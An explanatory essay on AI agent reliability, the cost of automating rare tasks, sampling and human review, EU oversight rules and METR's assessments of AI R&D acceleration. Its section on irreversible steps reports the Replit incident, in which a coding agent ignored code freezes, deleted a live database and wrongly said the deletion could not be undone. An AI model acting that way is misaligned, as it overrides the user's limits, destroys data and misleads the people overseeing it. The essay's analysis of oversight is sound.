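A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report complete confidence every time. Some people therefore think it is pointless to measure reliability separately, because models will become reliable once they are capable enough.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this as accuracy approaches 100%, but reply that current models are far from that level. Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can still differ in the way the steady and erratic agents do. The researchers also expect testers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so that perfect scores will stay rare.

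A more moderate version of the objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that people can perhaps live with an agent that is right 99% of the time, even if its errors are unpredictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list this among the reasons they could be wrong in *New Paper*, their post about the study's first version. They answer that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach full reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear.

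Whether a success rate is high enough depends on the stakes. A firm can tolerate a 1% error rate on invoices if it samples them regularly and can reverse a wrong entry. GPT-6 Astra's results give the objectors some support, since the more capable model was also much more consistent.

One-off work also makes it hard to know when a system has become good enough. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without an error, and showing one below 0.001% takes about 300,000. At 10,000 invoices a year, the manufacturer could collect 3,000 runs in under four months and 300,000 in 30 years. But the manufacturer expects to need only one restructuring plan. Even if an AI system wrote sound plans 99.9% of the time, the finance director could not learn this by counting its successes at her company, and pooling plans from thousands of other companies would bring back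 the question of whether theirs were the same kind of job.

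## When it pays to automate a task that is rarely done

An AI system can be good enough for a rare task and still not be worth setting up. Someone has to build or configure it, test it and connect it to the firm's records, and a task done four times a year gives the firm few chances to recover the expense.

### The break-even rule

Automating a task pays if

uses per year × saving per use > fixed cost per year

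The fixed cost is the cost of building the system, testing it and fitting it to the firm, spread over the years of use. The saving per use is what a person would cost, minus the cost of running the system, the cost of checking its work and the expected cost of errors. Errors cost money when a person has to redo work that fails the check, and when a mistake gets past the check and does damage. People make mistakes too, so only the damage beyond what theirs would cause counts. The rule depends on how often the task comes up, as well as on the costs of doing and checking it, which Catalini and colleagues compare in their model.

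Suppose the manufacturer has two tasks that each take an employee an hour, at a cost of $60. Its staff assess 10,000 customer damage claims a year, and four times a year they write to the lenders to explain the quarter's results. A dedicated AI system for either task would cost $100,000 a year. Each use would cost another $1 to run, $3 to check (a clerk spends an hour on one case in 20) and $6 in errors, which is $50 less than the employee's hour.

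At that saving, the system breaks even at 2,000 uses a year. It costs $100,000 for either task, but saves $500,000 on the claims and $200 on the letters.

A rare task can be worth automating if it takes long enough each time. If AI saves the same share of the time, a 2,000-hour job done once a year justifies as much spending as a one-hour job done 2,000 times a year.

### When every task needed its own system

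Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, applied this kind of reasoning to computer vision, AI that recognises things in images. They identified 420 O\*NET tasks that computer vision might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They surveyed people familiar with each task about how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated what a system of that accuracy would cost to build, train, maintain and run for five years.

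Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a camera that did it perfectly would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. They call the scale at which a system's savings cover its cost the "minimum viable scale", and most firms were below it. Only 23% of the wages US businesses paid for vision tasks went to work that was worth automating, although all the tasks were technically suitable.

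That estimate is out of date because it assumes that a firm collects data and trains a model for each task. *The Last Mile Problem in AI* separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customising it for one use, the "last mile". A developer can spread the training cost over all its customers. With a general agent that follows written instructions, the last mile may involve only writing those instructions.

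### What a general agent changes

Suppose an employee spends two hours a year, or $120, briefing a general agent on the lenders' letters. Whether this pays depends on how easily someone can check a letter. If the letter only restates figures from the accounts, checking it against them takes six minutes. If it also has to explain why sales fell and what the company will do about it, a manager may need half an hour. In both cases, one letter in ten fails the check and a person has to write it instead. With the harder letter, there is also a 4% chance that a misleading statement gets through and costs the company $500.

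| | Claims, dedicated system | Letters, dedicated system | Simple letters, general agent | Harder letters, general agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of a person, per use | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Running cost, per use | $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| Checking cost, per use | $3 | $3 | $6 | $30 |
| Expected error cost, per use | $6 | $6 | $6 | $26 |
| Saving per year | $500,000 | $200 | $184 | $8 |
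| Fixed cost per year | $100,000 | $100,000 | $120 | $120 |
| Net result per year | +$400,000 | −$99,800 | +$64 | −$112 |

The general agent removes almost all of the fixed cost, so whether automation pays then depends on checking and errors. Even if the briefing were free, using the agent for the harder letters would save only $8 a year. The clerk can check one claim in 20 because there are thousands of them, but a manager who checked one letter in 20 would read only one every five years.

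With a large one-off job, the cost of errors can outweigh everything else. If an adviser charges $200,000 for the restructuring plan and an unsound plan would cost the company $10 million, an AI plan that is two percentage points more likely to be unsound adds $200,000 in expected losses, which cancels out the fee saved.

Usage data suggest that briefing an agent can take little effort. In a June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the typical session producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat app and its office product, Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code users may have more practice at delegating, and the data don't show how much they edited the posts afterwards.

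Learning to brief an AI also takes time up front, but a user can apply the skill to every kind of task. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, and about three points more likely when the comparison was limited to the same kinds of task. Practice may explain only part of the difference, because Claude judged which conversations succeeded and people who had early failures may have stopped using it.

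Running costs are sometimes significant. If Claude Fable 5 spent its full $150 allowance on a $200 project in the Remote Labor Index, it would need a 75% chance of success to break even, not counting the cost of checking the work. Most attempts cost less than $150, but Fable 5's success rate was far below 75%.

A firm may also have to spend money on its records before an agent can use them. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, give the example of a sales strategy for an important customer, which may depend on knowledge that account managers and outside contacts have not written down. They suggest that some firms will need costly changes to their data and organisation before AI can do such work.

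That spending can be shared across many rare tasks, so no single task has to cover it. Suppose the manufacturer has 500 kinds of rare task, each with the same costs as the simple letters. Each kind yields $64 a year after the cost of its briefing, or $32,000 in total, so the firm could spend $20,000 a year on better records and still come out $12,000 ahead.

### Why near-perfect accuracy is seldom worth buying

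How often a task is done also affects how much a firm should spend on accuracy. If a mistake costs $500, lowering the error rate by one percentage point saves $50,000 a year on 10,000 claims but $20 a year on four letters. A firm will therefore pay to tune a system for the claims and accept whatever accuracy the general agent already has for the letters.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later paper from the same MIT-led group, let firms choose how accurate a system to build. A firm can do without AI, automate the task fully, or have the system do part of the work and people the rest. It picks the option with the lowest total cost:

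total cost = L × (1 − δ × r) + κ

Here L is the cost of having people do the whole task, δ is the share of the task that AI could do, and r is the share of that part that the system automates. The last term, κ, is the cost of building and running the system, and it rises steeply as r approaches 1.

Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 settings, varying the amount of data, the size of the model and the number of categories it had to tell apart. They estimate that a modest system for a two-category task, such as "defective" or "sound", takes over 80% of the labour that AI could do. With four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times larger, the share rises only to 91%. For a task with 500 categories, the same increases raise the share from 35% to 75%.

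As an example with invented prices, suppose that each firm spends $100,000 a year on a task AI could in principle do completely, and that several firms can share one system at no extra cost.

| Share of the work the system does | Cost of the system | Total cost for one firm | Total cost for 10 firms | Total cost for 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
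| 80% | $20,000 | **$40,000** | $220,000 | $2,020,000 |
| 91% | $40,000 | $49,000 | **$130,000** | $940,000 |
| 99% | $150,000 | $151,000 | $160,000 | **$250,000** |

A single firm spends least by using the cheap system and having people do the remaining fifth of the work. The near-perfect system is the cheapest choice only when 100 firms share it.

Using the 420 vision tasks from the earlier study, Li and colleagues estimate that firms building their own systems would automate 10.8% of the labour cost that vision AI could replace. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms, most of them small, would automate nothing. The automated share of that labour cost would rise to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group shared a system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy did. Even then, the automated work would account for less than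 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

The newer paper's firm-level estimate is less than half of Svanberg and colleagues' 23%, even though its model allows partial automation. The paper estimates the cost of accuracy differently and counts only the visual part of each task, so both figures depend heavily on these choices.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this only where systems serve few users. When systems are shared across the whole economy, 95.8% of the replaceable labour is fully automated. Systems for rare tasks do serve few users, but the sharing estimates assume that everyone in an occupation does the same task. This is nearly true of airport security screeners, because bags look much alike everywhere, but much less true of people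 who write to lenders.

The model also leaves out damage from mistakes, and it assumes that people can take over exactly where the system is unsure. A radiologist can do this if the system narrows a scan to three possible diagnoses. This is harder with current agents because their confidence often fails to separate good results from bad ones, as Rabanser and colleagues found.

For one-off work, partial automation usually means that AI produces a draft and a person finishes it. If repairs take about a third as long as the whole job, as METR's staff estimated for patches that had passed their tests, the draft saves about two hours on a three-hour job. That saving has to cover the time spent briefing the AI and finding the faults, as well as the cost of running it.

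### One check for several steps

How much checking a job needs also depends on how its steps fit together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does several steps in a row, called a chain, the person checks only the last one. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks an AI system to find the data, analyse them and draft a report, then reads only the report.

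If the result is wrong, the AI system tries the whole chain again, so

expected cost of a chain = cost of one attempt / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the chance that the AI system gets one step right. Each attempt is measured by the time a person spends on instructions and on checking the final step. Demirer and colleagues work through a three-step case in units of working time.

| Step | Cost if a person does it | Cost of one AI attempt | AI success rate | Cheapest way to do the step alone |
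|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | Person, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | Person, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the cheapest way to do each step separately, the job costs 35.4. If it gives all three steps to AI as a chain, the job costs 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6, on average. The chain succeeds about a quarter of the time, so the worker expects to check almost four attempts, but each attempt costs only 4. The firm gives AI the second step, even though AI usually gets it wrong, because having a person do that step would break the chain.

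The result depends on the final check taking no longer than before and catching every earlier mistake. Demirer and colleagues mention that checking might take longer for longer chains, but leave this out to keep the model simple. In their example, the final check takes 4 units, and the chain stops being worthwhile if the check takes more than about 9. Checking a restructuring plan probably would take that long, because a letter to the lenders can read well with the wrong loan balance in it, and catching the error means going back to the loan agreements. Retrying also helps only if the system doesn't repeat its mistake.

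To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's tasks with Anthropic's data on which of them people do with Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model sequence them. Tasks done with AI came in unbroken runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than random ordering would produce. When the researchers compared similar occupations or similar tasks, a task was also four to six percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the one before or after it was. These associations don't show that chaining caused the pattern.

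O\*NET lists rare tasks next to daily ones, which could distort the order. Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on frequent tasks only, using 12 definitions of "frequent". The strictest kept a task only if at least 65% of workers did it hourly or more often. Runs of AI tasks were longer than the random average in 11 of the 12 samples, but clearly longer in only four. In 65 of 66 estimates, AI was more likely to do a task if it also did a neighbouring one, though many estimates were imprecise because the samples were small. People thus seem to chain AI tasks in everyday work, but these tests excluded rare tasks, so they provide little evidence on whether people chain those.

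### A project with one custom part

Demirer and colleagues relate their model to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory describes production in which one failed part can ruin the whole product, so the parts' success rates multiply, as they do for a project with many requirements.

Suppose a project has nine standard parts, which AI gets right 99% of the time, and one custom part, which it gets right half the time. The project is worth $10,000 if every part is right and nothing otherwise. A person charges $500 per part and gets the standard parts right 99% of the time and the custom part right 95% of the time. The cost of AI is negligible.

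| Who does the work | Chance that every part is right | Expected value after paying the person |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all ten parts | 46% | About $4,600 |
| AI does nine parts, a person does the custom one | 87% | About $8,200 |
| A person does all ten parts | 87% | About $3,700 |

If AI did all nine standard parts perfectly, its chance of completing the project alone would rise only from 46% to 50%. Raising its success rate on the custom part from 50% to 60% would increase that chance more.

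When AI does the standard parts more reliably, the person's skill on the custom part also becomes more valuable. If AI got each standard part right only 90% of the time, it would get all nine right 39% of the time, and each percentage point of success on the custom part would add about $39 to the project's expected value. At 99% per part, each point adds about $91. A firm that automates the routine parts of its projects may therefore have good reason to pay more for an expert on the rest.

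The position of the custom part also matters. If it comes in the middle, a person has to check the AI's work twice, once before it and once after. If it comes first, AI can do the other nine parts in one chain with a single check. Demirer and colleagues give an example with four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the cheapest choice is for a person to do all four, at a cost of 28. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both and the cost falls to about 24.

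The evidence for this effect is mixed. Among 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order, those whose AI-suitable steps were more scattered used less AI. O\*NET occupations, whose tasks a language model had put in order, showed no clear effect.

O-ring reasoning applies to adoption as well as quality. Appel and colleagues point out that a firm may not use AI for a task because of a single obstacle, such as reasoning the model can't do, data the firm can't access or a lack of regulatory approval. Many custom projects face at least one such obstacle.

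### How large the long tail is

For each task, O\*NET publishes the share of workers who choose each point on a seven-point frequency scale. Few occupations consist mainly of constantly repeated tasks. In Demirer and colleagues' sample of 871 occupations, only 20 had five or more tasks that at least 65% of workers did hourly or more often.

A researcher could estimate the share of US working time spent on tasks that people do monthly or less by combining these answers with estimates of how long tasks take and how many people work in each occupation. That share would roughly measure the long tail, but it would miss much one-off work. An architect designs buildings every day, so O\*NET would count design as frequent, although no two buildings are the same. An annual stock count would be counted as rare, although it is nearly identical each year. O\*NET also records how often individual workers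 do a task, while the break-even rule depends on how often the whole firm does it. A task that each of 10,000 employees does once a year may justify a dedicated system.

AI use is heavily concentrated on a few tasks. Appel and colleagues sorted a sample of Claude use from August 2025 into O\*NET tasks. The least-used 80% of task categories accounted for 12.7% of conversations in the Claude app and 10.5% of use through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

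Under the break-even rule, use should be more concentrated on common tasks in the API than in the app, because a business has to build something before it can use the API, while anyone can type a rare request into the app. The gap was small in August 2025 but has grown since. The table shows the share of use that went to the ten most common tasks, based on data from Appel and colleagues, Anthropic (2026) and, for February, another Anthropic report.

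| | Claude app | API |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

Fixed costs are only one possible reason. Anthropic attributes part of the app's change to programmers moving their work to the API and to a rise in personal use. The figures also cover only one company's products, which programmers favour. In November 2025, fixing software errors was the most common task in both the app (6% of conversations) and the API (10% of records).

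The concentration of AI use in a few tasks doesn't by itself show that people avoid using AI for rare ones. As Appel and colleagues note, people debug software far more often than they negotiate circus contracts, so debugging would dominate even if AI were equally good at both. The November data included more than 3,000 work tasks, so people do try Claude on unusual work. A fairer test would divide each task's share of AI use by its share of working time and see whether the ratio falls as tasks become rarer. Demirer and colleagues have already linked Claude use to O\*NET's answers on how often tasks are done, so they have most of the data this test needs.

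## How to deploy and oversee AI on each kind of work

A firm that gives a task to AI has to decide how much of the work people will check. For repeated work, it can check a small random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Sampling doesn't work for a one-off job, so somebody has to review the job itself.

### Sampling repeated work

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice system now gets 1% of its 10,000 invoices a year wrong. The finance director wants to know if the error rate rises to 3%, which could happen after a model update, so the clerk checks a random sample and reports a problem if it contains too many mistakes.

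In a sample of 300 invoices, she should expect 3 mistakes at the old rate and 9 at the new one. If she raises the alarm at 7 or more mistakes, she will catch the rise about 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time when nothing has changed. If she checks 530 invoices and raises the alarm at 10 or more, she will catch the rise about 95% of the time, with a false alarm rate just under 5%. She therefore has to check 3% to 5% of the year's invoices.

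The sample would hardly need to grow if the firm had 100,000 invoices. For rare tasks, though, sampling saves little checking. If a task comes up 100 times a year, a reviewer would have to check about 70 of them to have the same 80% chance of telling three mistakes a year from one.

The sampling rate also determines how soon she can notice a change. The system codes 40 invoices a day, and at the higher error rate it makes two extra mistakes per 100 invoices.

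| Share of invoices she checks | Working days to collect a sample of 300 | Extra mistakes in that time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 6 |
| 1 in 4 | 30 | 24 |
| 1 in 10 | 75 | 60 |
| 1 in 33 | About 250 | About 200 |

A sensible plan is to check every invoice for about eight days after any change to the model or its instructions, then check only a few per cent.

A random sample reveals little about rare kinds of invoice. If 1% of invoices are in a foreign currency, a sample of 300 will contain about three, and a system that got all of them wrong would add only about three mistakes to the count. The clerk should therefore sample each unusual kind separately.

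### Reviewing a job that happens once

The finance director has to review the whole restructuring plan, but she can make it easier to check.

The director can start with the brief. Before the system drafts the plan, it can write one page of assumptions and questions for the board to correct. If the page included "any of the plants may close", the founder would object at once, even though nobody had thought to write that objection down. This step can also save time. Suppose the finished plan takes six hours to review, and there is a 30% chance that a wrong assumption forces the director to reject it and review a second version. Her expected review time is then 7.8 hours. If spending half an hour on the page of assumptions catches every such error, the total falls to 6.5 hours.

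She can also check intermediate results before the system builds on them. The cash forecast should start from the balance on the bank statement, and the list of loans should match the loan agreements. She has no document to check the choice of plant against, but she can ask for at least two options based on the same assumptions, which makes a weak argument easier to notice.

Finally, the plan can include predictions with dates, such as the cash balance after four weeks and the number of lenders who will have agreed by then. If cash is $2 million below the forecast in week four, she learns that something is wrong while she can still change most of the plan. These predictions can't show whether closing the other plant would have worked better.

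### Steps that are hard to undo

The clerk can correct a wrongly coded invoice, but the finance director can't withdraw an offer once the bondholders have accepted it. A good record on ordinary steps gives little assurance about ones that can't be undone, as an incident in July 2025 showed.

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, was using a coding agent from Replit to make a web app for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, an article on a University of Alicante blog, describes nine days of work, with both the app and the database on Replit's platform. Lemkin had trouble with the agent from early on. According to Tom's Hardware, he complained of unwanted changes, overwritten code and invented data, but still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day because he liked the agent's writing and its responses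 to his ideas.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without his permission. In an 18 July post quoted in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", and that by the end of the previous day they had rewritten the app's core pages and made them much better. The agent then deleted the live database.

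When Lemkin questioned the agent, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part", as Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The agent also told him that it couldn't undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But according to The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of a project, including its database. Replit did recover the data. Its chief executive apologised, and the company introduced safer rollbacks and a separation between databases.

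The good sessions gave little warning because they showed how well the agent could build pages, not whether it would leave the database alone. Eight days without a deletion is also a very short record, compatible with a daily risk of up to 31% by the calculation behind the rule of three. The agent had kept ignoring freezes when the consequences were small, which was a better warning. Lemkin would have learned more about the risk by counting the instructions it broke than by judging the quality of the app.

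His instruction to change nothing could not stop an agent that was still able to delete data. A firm can prevent this by giving the agent a copy of the data or read-only access. It can also make steps reversible, for instance by keeping the old customer database until a program has compared it with the new one. A person needs to approve every remaining irreversible step, even within repeated work. If 50 of the manufacturer's 10,000 invoices are for more than $50,000, someone should approve each of those before the bank pays it, while the clerk checks a sample of the rest.

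### Reviewers who lose their practice

These arrangements depend on people who can recognise a mistake and take over, and automation can weaken that skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

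Operators need practice to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator can bring a chemical process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only watched the controls for years may have lost that skill. Breakdowns call for unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice. Bainbridge, a psychologist, reported a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later operators wouldn't have.

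Even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators.

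The same could happen with invoice coding. If the system codes the ordinary invoices and the clerk gets only the unusual ones, her successor may never learn what an ordinary invoice looks like. Catalini and colleagues predict a similar loss of junior training.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. The clerk could similarly code her 300 sampled invoices from scratch before looking at the system's answers. At five minutes per invoice, this takes 25 hours a year, keeps her in practice and prevents the system's answers from influencing hers. The finance director has no sample to practise on, but she can write down which plant she would close, and why, before she opens the AI's plan.

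The analogy is limited because Bainbridge was mostly concerned with operators who have seconds or minutes to respond, while the finance director has days. Bainbridge accepted that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. Loss of attention is therefore a bigger danger in the steady flow of invoices than in one-off work, but loss of skill threatens both.

Recent evidence also suggests that human review is unreliable. In METR's study of code patches, maintainers rejected about a third of human-written patches that their own projects had already accepted. Some people hardly review at all. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, many participants with ChatGPT submitted its first output unedited. Neither result shows what share of AI mistakes a reviewer would find, because the maintainers were judging whether code was acceptable and the writers may have had little to correct.

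A firm can measure the share of mistakes a reviewer catches in repeated work. Suppose it adds 20 invoices with known mistakes to the clerk's sample and she finds 14. Her detection rate is about 70%, though with so few cases it could be anywhere from about 45% to 90%. At 70%, the 12 mistakes she once found in 400 invoices would mean there were about 17 in total, an error rate of 4.3% instead of 3%. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a live system fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting mistakes only in the audit sample, and telling the clerk about it, should avoid that problem.

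### How firms deploy agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Of the survey responses, their paper, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), concentrates on the 86 about systems already in use or in pilot tests.

| Practice among deployed agents | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent takes fewer than 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% |
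| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% |
| People check the results | 74% |
| An AI model judges the results | 52% |
| Fixed rules check the results | 42% |

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of their agents' steps in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment. Other teams gave agents read-only access or required a person's approval at critical steps.

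Two teams had an AI judge rate its confidence in every answer. Experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample is essential because a judge can be confident and wrong, as the Center for AI Safety's automated judge was about newer models.

Pan and colleagues don't separate repeated from one-off work, but their findings mostly describe repeated work, because a fixed sequence of steps makes sense mainly for work that recurs. Checking can be slow even on repeated work. The insurance team learned of some mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. One team that had to adapt its agent to each client found a standard benchmark infeasible. Switching to a newer model can also break a working agent, so some teams kept old models running. This supports checking extra samples of an agent's work after a model update.

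The survey is biased, since respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own professional networks. Its percentages also rest on few answers, with 60 people answering the question about steps and 31 the one about checking. Models have improved since 2025, and firms may now let agents run for longer.

### Pairing agents with experts

Upwork, the freelance marketplace, tested whether agents do better with expert help. According to VentureBeat, the test used more than 300 real client projects. *UpBench* (2025), the paper on the test's design, describes how rubrics divided each job into criteria a reviewer could verify and experts gave feedback on each one. Upwork reports that pairing agents with experts raised completion rates by up to 70% over agents alone. If that is a proportional increase, it would raise a 40% completion rate to at most 68%, and a 10% rate to at most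 17%.

Upwork earns its money from freelance work, so it has an interest in showing that agents need people. The jobs it studied were also much simpler than the restructuring plan. It left out open-ended and highly complex work, and nearly all the projects cost less than $500. Upwork says simple jobs like these make up less than 6% of the value of work on its platform.

People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* reports less favourable results. Agents working alone completed between 4% and 68% of jobs. Expert feedback helped but took much more time, and it never made them reliable across all the jobs.

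For a client, it is more useful to compare the agent with an expert working alone. Suppose a job takes an expert three hours. Giving an agent two rounds of feedback takes her two hours, and the result is acceptable 60% of the time. Otherwise she does the job herself. Her expected time with the agent is 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 hours, which is 12 minutes longer than working alone.

### When review is worth its cost

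Heavy review can cancel the saving from AI, and light review lets mistakes through. Reviewing a piece of work pays if

cost of the review < chance of a fault × share of faults the reviewer finds × loss from a fault

Suppose an invoice has a 1% chance of being wrong, a mistake costs $500, and a clerk finds 70% of mistakes. Reviewing one invoice prevents an expected loss of $3.50 but costs $5 of the clerk's time. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices in a year would cost $50,000 to prevent $35,000 of losses. Reviewing a sample of 300 costs $1,500 and lets the firm see when the error rate rises, but it corrects only about two of the year's 100 mistakes. The firm has to accept the other 98, which cost $49,000.

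The same calculation favours a thorough review of the restructuring plan. If an unsound plan would cost $10 million, and an outside adviser charges $20,000 to review it and finds half of serious faults, the review pays unless the chance of a serious fault is below 0.4%. By the rule of three, it would take about 750 sound plans in a row to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low.

A quick read might cost $1,000 and find one in ten serious faults. With a 5% chance of a serious fault, it prevents an expected loss of $50,000, far more than it costs. But the full review prevents $250,000, and the quick read leaves the company with $450,000 of expected loss. Most of the time nothing will go wrong after a quick read, so the director could easily conclude that it was enough.

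### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loan applicants. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them.

The duty does not yet apply. In its *EU AI Act Update*, the law firm Orrick (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus amendments moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed the start date for AI in regulated products by 12 months.

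The duty in Article 14 depends on what a system is for, not on whether the work is repeated or one-off, so it applies equally to a bank that assesses 10,000 loan applicants and one that assesses ten. Neither of the manufacturer's two jobs is on the list, although Article 14 might cover the plan if the system also chose which employees to dismiss.

The article requires oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, which allows sampling in one case and full review in another. It also requires overseers to be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output, which is part of Bainbridge's concern. But awareness doesn't maintain an overseer's own skill at the work, and a firm could formally meet the duty with a reviewer who has not done the job by hand for years.

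### Safety research and the pace of checkable work

The difference between checkable and open-ended work also matters for AI safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. For this assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

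METR concluded that the models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

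This is good evidence that progress on scored work has accelerated, but much weaker evidence about one-off research, because METR is uncertain how well these benchmarks reflect broader real-world ability. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

Two weeks later, METR published results on more open-ended work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above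 the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are hard to reconcile, though perhaps a design can clear METR's bar without being one its staff would use. Models are evidently getting better at this work, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Designing evaluations is a large part of safety work, and much of it is one-off, since a test that exposed the last model's faults may miss the next one's. If scored research speeds up and evaluation design doesn't, safety assessment will take up a larger share of the time between models. For example, if an advance that used to take 12 months now takes six, a safety assessment that needs four months of human work would take two thirds of the available time instead of one third.

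Some safety research, such as making a model resist hostile prompts, has results that can be checked, and AI may speed it up as much as other scored work. METR's assessment doesn't settle this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR had reached a conclusion.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether AI's judgement on hard-to-check research keeps pace with its more measurable skills. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, models two research skills separately. One is choosing experiments that work at a larger scale, which researchers can measure. The other is knowing whether the measurements reflect real value, which is harder to check. In the model, the first skill improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the second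 improves as fast, AI that outperforms top experts arrives in June 2027. If it improves by only half a standard deviation, the date is February 2029. Both rates are assumptions, so the model shows how much the date depends on how fast the second skill improves, but not which date is more likely.

The decision to release a new model is itself a one-off task. Even if the next model were no different from the earlier ones, twenty releases without a catastrophe would still be compatible with a risk of up to 14% per release. The next model will usually be more capable, so the record is weaker evidence than this figure suggests. Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already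 have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Developers can use the finance director's methods by stating in advance what result would stop a release, letting outsiders check intermediate results, and releasing a model in stages. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have downloaded, so publishing weights needs stricter review.

Outside checks work only if the checkers can show their evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), accepts some redaction in exchange for access but wants Congress to see the full report, by subpoena if necessary.
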